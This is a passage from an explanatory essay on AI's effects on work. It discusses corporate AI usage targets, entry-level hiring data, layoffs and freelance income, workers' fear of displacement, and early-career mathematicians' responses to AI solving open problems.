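In July headquarters halved the 200-query target after employees complained that it took too much time. The memo announcing the change was ambiguous, so 19 branches adopted the lower target immediately, others adopted it later, and 15 kept the old one until at least the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per person a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the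 drop, while the number of useful queries hardly changed.

Monthly sales also rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could observe. The time saved can hardly explain this increase, since 29 queries, even at two minutes each, take less than an hour, about 0.6% of a 160-hour month. The lower target may have removed a distraction at the end of the month, when some salespeople were trying to close deals. Branches that adopted it early may also have made other improvements at the same time. Their sales had not been growing faster beforehand, which makes that less likely but does not rule it out.

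A large share of the workforce first tried the tool after the company introduced a usage target, so the study does not show that such targets are useless. It also found that most of the queries lost when the target fell had little value. A company that judged its AI programme by the number of queries would have thought the lower target had made things worse.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

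A target puts more pressure on employees who doubt that they could find another job. The best-known evidence that AI is reducing job opportunities comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. They analyse payroll records from the company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026.

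Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most AI-exposed 40% of occupations fell by about 11% between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, while employment in the other occupations grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been with equal growth. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

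Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in these jobs were not losing or leaving them more often. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they gain through experience.

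Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. The next table shows how the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when the researchers adjust for some of these differences. It compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
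| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The larger fall in entry-level hiring is almost unchanged after adjusting for interest rates, an obvious alternative explanation because they rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain this difference. However, its measure of sensitivity to interest rates mostly reflects industries that produce goods and could miss effects on office jobs. The gap also remains when the paper excludes technology firms or computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring is not enough to explain it.

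The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the 95% confidence intervals for the last two estimates in the table include zero. If the pandemic disrupted young graduates' education and made employers less willing to hire them, the adjustment removes a source of error. But if AI now does what graduates learned at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

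The pandemic also complicates the timing. Up to mid-2020, employment of young people grew 13 percentage points faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. The most exposed occupations then lost 30 points relative to the least exposed. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, and most of that reversal happened before ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 came later, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

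The effect may be smaller in the economy as a whole. A large Census Bureau survey found a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP records. But in professional, information and financial services, which employ many knowledge workers, the two sources showed similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gaps.

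Slower hiring can make people with secure jobs more anxious too. Suppose a young analyst's yearly chance of losing her job falls from 10% to 8%, but finding another would take five months instead of three. Her expected time out of work rises from 0.3 to 0.4 months a year. She has more reason to keep up with her colleagues, even though her employer is less likely to dismiss her.

### Layoffs, pay and freelance earnings

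Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to weak sales. They may also avoid mentioning AI when it did play a part. Even an accurate count of layoffs would leave out the jobs that employers never filled, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the change.

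Salaries have moved much less than employment. In the ADP records, base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was not limited to young workers. Employers may find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut wages. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Still, the Danish study found no clear effect on earnings.

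Freelancers can lose income sooner than employees, because clients decide what to buy and what to pay for each job. In a 2024 paper, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations on the platform Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month than they otherwise would have and earned 5.2% less, and that a strong record did not protect them. In 2025, Ole Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% relative to the expected trend. But demand for machine learning programmers grew by 24%.

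A writer may therefore feel pressure to use AI to produce more and make up for lost work, while a machine learning programmer may feel it because they have more offers than before and give up more income by taking an afternoon off. Both studies cover the early years of ChatGPT, so neither measures how newer AI agents have affected freelance earnings.

### Why frequent users may fear displacement

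Frequent AI users are twice as likely as other employees to fear displacement, according to Gallup. They also tend to work in the jobs that AI could affect most, so the difference does not show that using AI makes people afraid.

Frequent AI users can be more likely to fear displacement even if using AI has no effect on that fear, because people in highly exposed jobs may both use AI more and fear displacement more. Suppose 150 people have highly exposed jobs and 250 have less exposed ones. Whether or not they use AI, 30% of the first group and 10% of the second fear displacement. If 90 people in the first group and 10 in the second use AI frequently, 28 of the 100 frequent users (28%) fear displacement, twice the rate among the 300 others (42 people, or 14%).

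Fear of losing their jobs can also lead people to use AI. An accountant might practise with it every evening because she has heard that her firm plans to cut staff. AI use may cause some fear too, since a person who watches an agent finish her usual work in ten minutes may worry that it could replace her. Giving a random half of a group an AI tool and tracking everyone's fears would help distinguish these explanations.

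### Young mathematicians and the race to publish

Mathematicians may spend years on one problem, and young ones compete for a small number of permanent jobs, largely through their published papers. In 2026 AI tools began to solve major open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then asked other early-career mathematicians how they felt about this. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions, collected between 17 September and 8 October.

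Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) also reports that AI had made 77% feel less motivated to do research and 10% feel more motivated, and that 76% expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get.

In an MIT mathematics department survey, about 55% of respondents disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. Yet 62% of those with a subscription paid for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top ChatGPT plan. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese article on the survey, attributes this spending more to fear of falling behind than to enthusiasm.

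Some of the written answers closely resemble the game between Ana and Ben. One respondent would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with people who do, and would "strictly abide" by limits if the whole field agreed on them. Another avoided AI to develop as a mathematician, but saw students who used it publish more papers. A third had an adviser who expected heavy AI use, which made it harder to learn slowly.

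The risk that somebody else will publish first is greatest for long projects. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an AI tool or a rival using one will solve the problem. A mathematician who needs two months has a 90% chance of finishing first. Her chance falls to 54% if she needs a year and 16% if she needs three years. One respondent had already been put off at least two projects by the thought of spending two months on a problem that AI might then solve in a single attempt. Mathematicians may therefore choose shorter projects even when they have plenty of undisturbed time.

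Others described benefits. One person could now work on several projects at once, and spent less time on small details and more on how the pieces fit together. But they had become more pessimistic, because AI might soon take over fitting the pieces together too. Another got stuck less often but had missed some obvious ideas, since it is hard to keep looking for ideas when AI has just offered five.

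Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. They also count someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% the same as someone who has decided to leave. On the other hand, almost all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems.

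### Whether faster results help mathematicians understand more

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. They argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026) that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without anyone understanding more. The medical-device company had a similar problem when it judged how well its employees used AI by counting their queries.

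The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows how wide the gap can become. DeepTech reports that a number theorist at Anthropic and the company's model Claude completed the proof in about six weeks, and that a computer checked every line. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems, sees less reason to worry. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He therefore thinks that proofs produced by AI and checked by computer give mathematicians more to build on, and that having too many to study will force them to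 decide what is worth understanding. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen likewise predicts enormous gains for economic science, although he finds the prospect disturbing and expects to lose some of his own status.

AI can give mathematicians more questions to study while removing their incentive to spend years on any one of them. Those with permanent jobs are better placed to benefit. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career". A graduate student who spends a year understanding a computer's proof may have no new theorem to show an employer.

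Universities rewarded the number of papers long before AI could write them, so AI companies did not create that incentive. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, was dissatisfied with the declaration for this reason. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments give more weight to talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and not treat papers alone as decisive. Candidates would still compete, but time spent understanding a proof would help them more than it does now. Departments would also take longer to choose. With 300 applicants, an hour of discussion with each would take one professor more than seven working weeks, so most departments would probably still use papers to decide whom to invite.
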